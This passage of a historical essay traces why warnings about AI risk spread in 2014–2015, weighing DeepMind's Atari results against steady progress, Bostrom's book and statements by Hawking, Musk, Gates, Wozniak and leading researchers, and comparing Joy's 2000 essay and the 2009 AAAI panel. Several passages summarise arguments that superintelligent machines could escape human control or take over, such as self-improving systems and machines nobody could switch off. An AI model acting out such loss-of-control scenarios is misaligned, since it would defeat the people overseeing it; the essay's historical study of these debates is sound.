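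Recent achievements come in near the beginning, to support the statement that AI research is "progressing rapidly". The authors list five:

- self-driving cars
- the victory of Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, at *Jeopardy!* in 2011
- Siri, Apple's phone assistant
- Google Now
- Cortana, Microsoft's assistant

Only Cortana, a phone assistant Microsoft had unveiled at the start of that month, was really new. The sentence must therefore have been written or revised shortly before publication, more than two months after the news of the DeepMind sale, yet it does not mention the Atari program.

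They go on to call these products "merely symptoms of an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", in the Independent's version. Tegmark's 2013 answer has nothing like this, so somebody added the point about investment later. It may have been Russell, who had told GiveWell that February to expect a race to improve and deploy powerful AI, like the one over nuclear weapons. The phrase is the closest the article comes to mentioning Google's purchase of DeepMind, which could well have been one of the investments they had in mind. They could also have been thinking of the hiring of Hinton and LeCun, or the billion dollars that IBM had promised to spend on Watson.

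### Why the article leaves out DeepMind

Neither DeepMind nor Atari appears in the article, which would be surprising if the Atari results had alarmed its authors. They were warning about machines that could outdo people at everything, and a program that taught itself several games supports that warning much better than a digital assistant that sets alarms and looks up restaurants. Russell had the expertise to judge the preprint, and newspapers had written about DeepMind in January.

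But the authors were writing for a general news site. Most of its readers had used a phone assistant or seen someone use one, but very few had heard of the Atari program, which was described in a workshop paper. A writer with one sentence for examples will usually choose familiar ones, even if others are more convincing. Two of the examples also came from a text Tegmark had already published. So the authors might well have listed the same examples even if the Atari results had privately alarmed them.

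The omission is therefore only weak evidence that DeepMind didn't influence the authors, but it is stronger evidence that the article didn't spread alarm about DeepMind's work. People who read this first serious warning in the wave learned nothing from it about the company or its program, so if they became worried, it was for other reasons.

### Russell's long-standing concern

Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, and he had been raising AI's long-term effects for about twenty years. The first edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, had a section near the end called "What If We Do Succeed?" A later edition, also published before DeepMind existed, discusses "friendly AI" and names Yudkowsky. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss what major advances would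 do to the world in the long term.

Russell described the workshop to GiveWell about a month after the sale became public and seven weeks before *Transcendence* opened. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), are the best record of his thinking before the article. By then he believed that the case for putting off the question was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, and he gave two reasons.

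One reason was that progress had sped up in many areas of AI, including the design of autonomous systems. The other was that a company or researcher could gain billions of dollars from a small improvement in an algorithm, and the pressure to improve would grow as more industries adopted AI.

This is direct testimony, from before the first serious warning, that progress in AI made an expert think the danger needed attention now. It supports steady progress as the explanation much better than a single result, because Russell talked about many areas and several years. His point about money also differs from the argument that the price Google paid for DeepMind proved something, because he was describing a lasting incentive that would have existed even if DeepMind had stayed independent.

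The notes are GiveWell's summary of Russell's main points, not a transcript. They do not mention DeepMind, but they do not name any other AI program either, so we can conclude little from the omission. Russell did discuss reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari program, as an example of how hard it is to give a machine the right goal, but his objection would have been equally valid in 1995.

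Russell also told GiveWell why his colleagues avoided the subject. Some associated it with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. Others took any talk of danger as an attack on the field, and most were busy with research that would be useful sooner. He thought they misunderstood their own interests, because society would accept advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe. In his view, reckless use could prevent the field from delivering any of the benefits it was promising.

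Russell proposed a retreat of one or two weeks at which about a dozen researchers would work out a technical framework for studying the risks. He suggested that GiveWell also talk to Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Nick Bostrom and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. Horvitz, Selman and Bostrom later took part in FLI's Puerto Rico project as organisers or speakers. Russell was therefore already thinking about a small expert meeting in February 2014, before the film and any of the famous warnings.

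Russell has also described an insight he had in Paris while on sabbatical. *AI and Uncertainty*, an article based partly on a 2022 interview with him, dates it to a winter evening in 2014. He was riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which he was about to practise. It struck him that AI's purpose should be to improve the quality of human experience. A machine cannot know in advance exactly what that requires, so it should stay uncertain about people's goals and keep learning about them, instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

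The evening in the Metro cannot explain how Russell's concern began, because he was looking for a way to keep machines from pursuing the wrong goal, and so already believed that they might. Russell was also recalling it eight years later, and "winter 2014" could mean either end of the year. Still, DeepMind plays no part in his story.

### What Russell said about the Atari program

Russell did eventually comment on DeepMind's work, which had clearly impressed him. The introduction to his March 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, republished in the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*, describes how a network had learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said.

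He was reacting to the *Nature* paper, which had come out about a week earlier. The magazine called it a "bombshell" and said the network played better than humans "in a matter of hours". This overstated the result, since the program needed the equivalent of weeks of play for each game and still scored well below the human tester on many of them.

Russell is not known to have said anything about the program before the *Nature* paper. By March 2015 he had helped write the Hawking article, drafted FLI's open letter and become its first signatory. In its introduction, Quanta described his concerns as "longstanding" and said that rapid advances in AI had made them more urgent, which agrees with what he told GiveWell a year earlier. The Atari results probably added to that urgency in 2015. He left no record that the preprint had already done so in 2014.

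### Hawking's answer to the BBC

Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. He was answering a technology reporter's question about the new system he used to speak, which relied on a rather modest form of AI. Intel had built it with help from SwiftKey, a British company whose phone keyboard learns how a person writes and suggests the next word. In the same interview, Hawking talked about terrorists' use of the internet and explained why he wanted to keep his robotic voice.

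Hawking argued that a machine equal to people could redesign itself faster and faster, while humans evolve too slowly to keep up. I. J. Good had made this argument in 1965, without the comparison to biology. Hawking did not connect it with any recent result, and he called existing systems "primitive" and said they had proved very useful. A film prompted his first warning in 2014, and a new speech system prompted his second. Neither was a research advance that suggested machines would soon escape control.

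### How Gates changed his mind

Gates is the most useful of the four for testing the explanations because he had been fairly relaxed about AI in public before concern spread in 2014. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* includes his appearance on Australian television in May 2013, when an audience member asked whether AI would surpass the human mind. Gates said it would, but that it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". He called the problem solvable and said people would have to deal with other problems first, such as climate change.

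Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected superhuman AI by about 2030. If Gates meant the multiple literally, he expected it near the end of the century.

By January 2015 Gates sounded different. In an interview published on the 21st, he told the journalist Steven Levy that he was more in "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in "the Google camp". (Joy, a computer scientist, had published a well-known warning about new technologies in 2000.) Gates thus associated Google, which had owned DeepMind for a year, with people who were not worried enough, but he did not mention the company's research as a reason for worry.

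A week later, Gates answered questions on Reddit, where a user asked how great a threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* reproduces his answer. He expected machines to do many jobs without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. In the same session he promoted Personal Agent, a Microsoft project meant to remember things for its users and help them decide what to pay attention to.

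Gates gave his fullest explanation on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, a business conference in China, where Robin Li, the head of Baidu, interviewed him and Musk together. According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), Gates said his view of the danger was no different from Musk's and that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*.

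He then argued that people are born with a general method for turning experience into knowledge, but that it runs on a slow brain with a small memory. People can pass on what they know only by talking, and every baby has to start again. A computer running the same method would have none of these limits, he said. It could read everything on the internet, as Watson had begun to show, and would pass the human level almost at once.

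This is close to the first step of Bostrom's argument, and Gates had just recommended Bostrom's book. According to 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), Gates called this learning method something "we have not done in software". A month earlier, *Nature* had published the Atari work, which Hassabis described as the first general learning system of its kind. As a founder of Microsoft, Gates had probably heard of it but did not think it came close to what he meant. Whether or not he knew of the Atari results, he did not give them as the reason for his concern.

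Gates changed his mind between May 2013 and January 2015. The Atari preprint, DeepMind's sale, Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and FLI's open letter all fell within those twenty months, so the dates alone cannot show which of the five explains the change. Gates mentioned Musk and Bostrom, which favours the book and the earlier warnings, but he never said what had first made him reconsider.

### Wozniak and his pets

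AI was one of several topics in Wozniak's interview, which the Australian Financial Review published in March 2015. VentureBeat reported that he also had doubts about the most expensive Apple Watches and thought Apple should make cars.

Wozniak said that computers would take over from humans, "no question", and that they might get rid of slow people to run companies more efficiently. He said he had long dismissed writers such as Kurzweil but now saw their predictions coming true. In the interview, which the blog Afflictor quotes at length, he also named Hawking and Musk as people who had predicted the same thing. The only technical trend he mentioned was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and he thought the danger might pass if that doubling stopped.

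Wozniak's statement that he had long dismissed such ideas does not fit well with what he had said four years earlier. In June 2011 he told a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast that "we lost the battle to the machines long ago", according to Oneindia's *Machines to dominate humans in near future* (2011). He expected computers to match the human brain within his lifetime and to keep people as pampered pets. International Business Times' *Steve Wozniak* reported his warning that nobody would be able to turn the machines off. He added that his comment about the machines winning was "partly a joke", according to Neowin's *Wozniak*.

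In June 2015, three months after an interview in which he had expressed worry about AI, Wozniak told a technology conference in Texas that he was no longer afraid. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports him saying that clever machines would see that they had to preserve nature, including people, and would treat humans much as people treat dogs. He now thought this was hundreds of years away.

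Wozniak used the same image half as a joke in 2011, as a threat in March 2015 and as a comfort in June 2015. No result in AI research explains a change from fear to comfort within three months. His mood, the audience and the tone of the news seem to have mattered at least as much as the research. His March interview is good evidence that Hawking's and Musk's warnings had reached him, but poor evidence of what AI could do at the time.

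### Who cited whom

The table shows what each speaker named as evidence or authority.

| Speaker and occasion | Date | Achievements named | People or books named | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, conversation with GiveWell | 28 February 2014 | Faster progress in many areas; autonomous systems | Bostrom | Not mentioned |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, article | April 2014 | Self-driving cars, Watson, Siri, Google Now, Cortana | Good, Vinge, *The Second Machine Age* | Not mentioned |
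| Hawking, BBC | 2 December 2014 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Gates, Reddit | 28 January 2015 | None | Musk | Not mentioned |
| Russell, Quanta | March 2015 | The Atari results, among others | None | Its Atari program |
| Wozniak, Australian Financial Review | March 2015 | None, apart from Moore's law | Kurzweil, Hawking, Musk | Not mentioned |
| Gates, Boao Forum | 29 March 2015 | Watson | Musk, *Superintelligence* | Not mentioned |

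Gates and Wozniak spoke later than Musk and Hawking. Gates cited Musk, and Wozniak cited both men, but neither Musk nor Hawking is known to have cited them in return. Headlines counted all four together, so a reader in the spring of 2015 could easily have concluded that four eminent people had examined the technology separately and all become alarmed, although Gates and Wozniak were partly repeating Musk and Hawking. The number of famous names is therefore better evidence of how the warnings spread than of how much AI had advanced.

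The later statements also cite fewer AI achievements. Russell and his co-authors opened with evidence that AI was progressing. By 2015, Gates could answer a question about superintelligence by citing Musk, because his readers already knew what Musk thought. This fits the idea that the warnings had begun to prompt further warnings.

In March 2016 a Reddit user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat. According to Hutt (2016), in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Gates replied that he shared their view, but he described it as a worry about "a few people" controlling an extremely intelligent system. Hawking and his co-authors had explicitly separated the question of who controls AI from whether anyone can control it, and they considered the second more important in the long term. Gates seems to have cited Musk and Hawking to express a general concern about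 AI, not because he had learned his reasons from them.

### How much people know about their own reasons

People can report an argument far more easily than a change of mood. If two years of news about cleverer phones and expensive start-ups had gradually made Gates readier to believe Bostrom, he would probably remember the book and not the news. Statements like these therefore tend to give too much credit to books and people, and too little to slow background changes. If a statement mentions neither steady progress nor the Atari results, the omission counts more against the Atari results, because a single startling demonstration is the kind of thing people remember and like to describe.

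Most of the statements were also very short. Gates's Reddit answer has five sentences, and Hawking was replying to a question about his keyboard. Neither answer had room for a list of influences, so their failure to mention DeepMind is weak evidence. The omissions are somewhat stronger evidence when taken together, particularly since Gates at Boao and Russell with GiveWell had time to go into detail. The strongest evidence comes from statements that conflict with a proposed explanation, such as Tegmark's argument from 2013 and Gates's remark that nobody had yet built a general learner.

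Gates's views shifted after 2015, which is another reason to rely on what he said at the time. Inverse reported that he later told the Wall Street Journal that he and Musk disagreed and that the control problem was not imminent. In August 2026 he called for making the risks of AI "the world's top priority", according to GigaLaw's *Bill Gates Says AI Insiders Privately Worried About Risks*. If he had written his memoirs in either period, he would probably have remembered his 2015 concern differently.

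## Why the warnings of 2000 and 2009 did not spread

In January 2015 Gates sided with Musk and Bill Joy, who had made headlines in 2000 with an essay on technologies that might wipe out humanity, including intelligent robots. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers discussed whether people could lose control of machines, and the story made the front page of a national newspaper. Neither the essay nor the panel led to a wave of warnings, conferences and grants about AI risk like the one that began in 2014. Whatever set off that wave was therefore probably missing or much weaker in 2000 and 2009.

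### Joy's argument

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He had developed an early version of the Unix operating system at Berkeley, helped to create the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Markoff (2000) reported on the essay for the New York Times on 13 March, the day the April issue of Wired went on sale. He wrote that such warnings were not new but had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

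In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent robots might be close. Like Musk fourteen years later, he began to worry after a conversation with someone he respected. Then, in the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected the regular doubling of computing power to stop around 2010, but now he thought it could continue for another thirty years. Twenty doublings, one every eighteen months, would multiply computing power by about a million, which he judged would be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person by 2030.

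He based his forecast almost entirely on hardware, and no result in AI research had alarmed him. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the ability to "think" was "so clearly absent" from the computers he worked on.

The essay is about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices out of individual molecules). Joy thought all three posed a danger that earlier weapons did not, because their products could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large plants, but he thought these technologies would need little more than knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. His examples include an engineered plague and "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that crowds out all living things.

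Joy borrowed his robot scenarios from others. Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, had compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. People lose control in both scenarios, but Joy said little about why a machine might pursue a goal its makers never intended, which is the centre of Bostrom's argument. Much of Joy's essay concerns what malicious or careless people might do.

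He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up some kinds of research. He rejected defensive shields as either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that checking compliance would be much harder this time, because inspectors would have to look inside companies that were developing the new technologies for profit.

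### How people received it

The essay got far more immediate attention than the Hawking article did in 2014. *Rants & Raves* (Wired, 2000), the magazine's letters page, quotes a Times of London report that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Wired was praising its own cover story, but the signed letters are impressive enough. In them, two Nobel laureates shared Joy's concern, Sun's chief executive said people should spend more time on the issues, and an officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences promised "serious studies". In May Joy spoke at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation, at an event co-sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) quotes him as saying there that he would not work on nanotechnology.

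Two of the published replies dealt with AI directly. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, and pessimists had expected a nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators and treaties then greatly slowed the technology. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces to steer the new technologies. They considered the fear of robots premature because robots could not learn "in any significant way", and they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old.

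The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos was blunter in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000). He wrote that faster chips would not make machines cleverer, just as moving your arms faster does not make you brighter. He saw nothing "on the research horizon" that would lead to intelligent machines, and proposed waiting to see whether the danger had any basis beyond imagination.

Few people supported relinquishment, even among those who took the danger seriously. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) called Dertouzos shortsighted and said he shared Joy's concern about machines that copy themselves, but he too rejected relinquishment.

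### What followed the essay

Institutions and money did follow in the other two fields. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, a draft paper on American research policy, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted 183 references to nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think Joy's essay contributed to this increase about as much as the launch of a large federal nanotechnology programme in 2000.

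In September 2000 the NSF held a two-day workshop on what nanotechnology might do to society, and over four years it spent about $10 million on studying this, the same amount Musk later gave FLI. But the money might well have come without Joy's essay. Bennett and Sarewitz trace the government's commitment to older programmes on the ethics of genetics and the human side of climate change, and to advice given in 1999 by the commission that Joy co-chaired.

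Nanotechnology researchers also fought back. Prominent scientists insisted that self-copying molecular machines were impossible, and according to Bennett and Sarewitz they kept Joy's scenario out of most mainstream discussion. The two writers suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that the attack was so vigorous because the idea threatened research, and that chemistry had little to do with it. If such machines were possible, there would be a strong case for stopping some research. Most scientists found this unthinkable, so they had a reason to believe that the machines were impossible.

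Joy himself moved towards biology. By 2006 his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for projects on biological defence and epidemics, he told New Scientist (Huang 2006, *How much do we need to know?*). Nothing comparable is known to have followed for AI. In 2000, readers whom Joy had frightened about robots had almost nowhere to donate, because MIRI's forerunner was new and tiny and FHI did not yet exist.

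### Whether the crash and the attacks of 2001 silenced the warning

Bad timing alone might explain the silence after 2000. American technology shares peaked on the Friday before Joy's essay went on sale. By the end of 2003, Sun's shares had lost 95% of their value and Joy had left the company. People who have just watched an industry collapse may find it hard to fear that its products will soon take over the world. The newly rich, who might have paid for research, also had less to give.

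The crash cannot be the whole explanation, because interest in nanotechnology and its dangers grew throughout it. Federal spending on the field rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004. If the public had simply lost interest in alarming technologies, interest in nanotechnology should have fallen too.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a clearer effect, at least on Joy. He was living in New York, and a friend of his was on one of the planes. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview (Reiss, 2003), he said that he had written two book manuscripts since the essay. He dropped the first, a "wake-up call", because people no longer needed one after the attacks. He was now worried about small groups with powerful weapons. He still stood by everything in the essay, but robots were no longer part of the argument he was making.

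He kept back the second manuscript, which was about what to do, because he was not satisfied with his own answers. He also said that the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions, and that a short list of suggestions he published in the Washington Post soon afterwards got less attention than he would have liked.

The attacks help to explain why Joy changed the subject, but they came eighteen months after his essay, so other people had already had time to take up the part about AI. FLI needed less time than that in 2014 and 2015 to go from its opening event to funded research projects. The debate also did not stop immediately after the attacks. Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), a discussion programme with Joy and Kurzweil about machines that surpass people, dates from that December.

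### The panel of 2008 and 2009

The second warning, which was only partly a warning, came from inside the field. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Andrew Ng, whom Baidu later hired. The list does not include Stuart Russell, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, or anyone from MIRI or FHI.

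AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass people, and to sort out the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. That anxiety was a large part of the motive for the study. Horvitz said the society would have had to make a statement sooner or later, given how many people in technology were talking about intelligent machines. The chairs mention Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Other people's predictions seem to have prompted the study more than any laboratory result.

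The panel's members worked in three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. After months of emails and calls, they met at Asilomar in California in late February 2009. Molecular biologists had suspended some of their experiments and then met there in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for this history, but in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they saw little further resemblance. The biologists had faced sudden advances that needed an urgent response, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

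The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and then focusing on nearer problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and liability for a machine's mistakes.

The panel did, however, want more research on predicting and verifying what complex systems would do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. In 2009 these suggestions appeared near the end of a paragraph and came with no funding. Similar ideas reappeared in the research priorities that accompanied FLI's open letter in 2015.

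Horvitz, Selman and six colleagues spent an hour presenting the study at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July. Ten days later, the New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The headline was more alarming than the article, which reported that the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of superintelligence. It gave more space to crime, jobs and armed drones. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had gone into the meeting optimistic and believing that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He said the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

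The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the members, thought the front-page story read a little like bad science fiction. But in Fortnow (2009), *The Singularity*, he also reported that his colleague David McAllester, who had sat on the panel, thought machines would definitely outthink people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades. McAllester expected this to happen once a computer could improve itself and the improved version could do the same. At least one member therefore accepted the first step of the argument about AI risk, which readers could not have guessed from the chairs' summary.

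The final report that the chairs expected does not seem to have appeared. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a long-running project that grew out of the panel, but the project began only after the wave of concern was under way.

### The three cases side by side

| | Joy, 2000 | AAAI panel, 2009 | The wave, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible AI progress | Little; faster chips instead | Steady, but disappointing to researchers | Fast, above all in vision and speech |
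| Book-length argument | Kurzweil and Moravec, neither mainly a warning | *The Singularity Is Near*, largely hopeful | *Superintelligence* |
| Famous speakers | Joy, well known in technology | None outside the field | Hawking, Musk, Gates |
| Standing organisation | None behind the essay | AAAI, but the panel was temporary | MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI |
| Large donor | None known for AI | None known | Musk, then Open Philanthropy |
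| AI researchers in support | Few | Took part, but mostly sceptical | Thousands signed a mild letter |
| Research agenda | None; a proposal to stop some research | Scattered suggestions | FLI's priorities and 37 funded projects |

A table like this cannot isolate a cause. The wave differs from both earlier cases in nearly every row, so any of those differences could be the one that mattered, or none of them. The table also leaves out several important differences. For example, in 2014 social media could carry a warning to millions of people within hours, and technology companies were competing for AI researchers.

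The comparison can still show that some things are not enough by themselves, since a single failure proves that. In 2000, Joy was a respected technologist, his essay received heavy press coverage, and Nobel laureates wrote sympathetic letters, but no wave of concern followed. Hawking and Musk were considerably more famous than Joy, so greater fame might have succeeded where his failed. But the Hawking article drew a smaller reaction in its first weeks than Joy's essay did, so the size of the initial reaction was evidently not decisive. Likewise, AI's main scientific society took up the subject through the panel and got it onto a front page without starting a movement, although the panel's members had said that there was not much to worry about.

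What each asked for probably mattered too. Joy wanted scientists to abandon some of their work, and the panel wanted the public to calm down. FLI offered researchers money to do more research, which was much easier to support.

### What the sceptics gave as their reasons

In 2000 Brown, Duguid and Dertouzos dismissed the danger from intelligent machines largely because machines could not learn and no promising method was in sight. In 2009 the panel saw no urgency, and its chairs mentioned the disappointing pace of progress. These objections were about the state of the technology, and they became harder to make after 2012.

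Selman is the best witness to the change, because he co-chaired the 2009 panel and spoke at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015. In his slides for that talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the panel had seen no great urgency and found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he says, the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

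His main reason is that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and learning from reward on the assumption that the machine would be given a description of its surroundings. Now they could connect those methods to a working perception system. He also lists deep learning, large human-labelled datasets, and unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu. He lists neither DeepMind nor its Atari program, although a program that goes from pixels to actions would have illustrated his point well.

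This is only Selman's impression, and his audience wanted to hear why the subject had become timely. He was also describing how close powerful AI seemed, not how frightening it was, and he was not very worried about superintelligence. Still, he was comparing the same research community at two dates, which avoids some of the differences that weaken the comparison with Joy. His account supports the view that steady progress was a background condition, with the companies' investment as part of it.

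The sale of DeepMind is harder to judge this way. No similar deal preceded the warnings of 2000 or 2009, so they may have failed to spread because there was no such deal. They could equally have failed for lack of *Superintelligence*, Musk, or FLI.

CSER launched soon after the ImageNet result of 2012, but no wave of concern followed in 2013. This narrows the possible explanations slightly. Either AI progress had not yet gone far enough, or something else was still missing, such as the research programme and money that both Joy in 2000 and CSER lacked.

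## What deep-learning researchers made of the warnings

The researchers who had developed deep learning were among the people best able to judge DeepMind's Atari preprint. If the results were frightening in themselves, these researchers should have been alarmed before any physicist or investor was. Khatchadourian writes that many people in AI saw the importance of the Atari results immediately, but he also found that the people who dismissed the danger mostly worked in AI.

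### What the best-known researchers said

Yann LeCun, who had just taken charge of Facebook's new laboratory, gave his opinion before the warnings began, in an interview that the website KDnuggets published on 20 February 2014. This was less than a month after the news of the DeepMind sale and two months before the Hawking article. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked him whether AI would reach the singularity that Kurzweil had predicted.

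LeCun expected machines to rival people eventually, but he compared AI research to driving in thick fog. He said a new method feels like an open highway but may be "a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end". He named five earlier methods that had raised extravagant hopes and then met a backlash, and he thought the same might happen to deep learning.

He also pointed out that progress may follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs faster and faster before it levels off. The early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so a few years of falling error rates cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating or level off. Nine months later Musk called progress in AI close to exponential, a conclusion LeCun did not draw even though he knew the published results at least as well.

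On 19 November 2014, a few days after Musk's comment appeared on Edge, Mark Zuckerberg hosted him for dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, where LeCun and others from Facebook tried to change Musk's mind about the danger. LeCun recalled Musk replying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous" (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

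Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, was more dismissive. In 2015 he said he did not work on "not turning AI evil" for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post that quotes the remark, adds that he saw no realistic path to a machine becoming sentient and turning evil. Ng repeated the comparison at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng did expect robots to take people's jobs. A year later he complained that hype about evil AI was hiding this more serious problem, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

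Yoshua Bengio told a reporter in January 2014 that true AI was far off, and he explained why in an interview published on 29 January 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight 2016). Asked whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control, he answered that people do not build AI that way. He said that a learning program improves very slowly, from millions of examples, and only at a specialised task. Before a self-driving car can recognise pedestrians, people have to mark them in huge numbers of pictures, which is not how humans or animals learn. "We're missing something big," he said.

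His point about labelled pictures fits the ImageNet networks better than DQN, which learned from the game score. Bengio worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about machines taking over. But he answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether people should already be thinking about the eventual consequences of AI.

Geoffrey Hinton thought AI was decades away but was pessimistic about the outcome. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070". Hinton said he belonged to "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian asked him afterwards whether people could control an AI, and Hinton replied that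 less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Apart from the date, this is very close to Bostrom's view.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex" in the summer of 2015. But he told Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had written a short paper about them decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said nobody responsible expected anything like AI within five to ten years, and he wanted to see evidence from anyone who disagreed.

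### Whether a clever machine would have goals of its own

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes another objection from Etzioni, one that did not depend on dates. He wrote that the popular fear of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". A machine may be extremely capable without having desires of its own. LeCun drew the same distinction for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which appeared within days of Gates's answer on Reddit.

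The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is a good answer to films in which a computer wakes up and rebels, but a poor one to Bostrom, whose paperclip factory only pursues the goal its makers gave it. The distinction would help if engineers built capable machines that did not pursue goals at all. An ImageNet network does not pursue goals, but DQN, the Atari program, does. A researcher who relied on the distinction therefore had more reason to notice DQN than the ImageNet results.

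Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, criticized Bostrom's book in 2016. His main argument was that any model of the world simplifies it, that the errors grow with predictions further into the future, and that beyond some point extra computing power hardly helps. He compared this to machine tools. People used early tools to make more precise ones, and used those to make still more precise ones, but physical limits slowed the process. Lawrence expected intelligence to level off similarly, probably well above the human level but not unimaginably far above it.

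He also argued that an intelligent agent unsure of its predictions would often wait, whereas Bostrom's machines use up the world to make sure they reach a goal. In his view, people balance many conflicting goals, so a machine with one simple goal would be worse than people at something important and would not count as superintelligent. Bostrom could reply with his orthogonality thesis, since a simple goal does not make a machine less intelligent by his definition. The argument about prediction is harder to answer because it concerns how much a machine could gain from being cleverer.

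Lawrence found it strangest that the book hardly mentions data. He thought recent successes came from much larger datasets and more computing power, not from a new idea. He was more worried about machines that already use personal data to predict what people will do. Like Ng and Bengio, he thought AI could do harm, but he feared that talk of a distant catastrophe would distract people from existing problems.

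### Researchers who were worried

DeepMind's founders are the obvious counter-example, since they were closest to the Atari results and were worried, but Shane Legg's worry predated any results. His 2008 thesis ends with the warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. In a later interview he predicted an AI boom around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, after which the risks would "start to become practically important". His concern therefore came from thinking about what intelligence is and where the field was heading, and he already had it when he helped to found the company.

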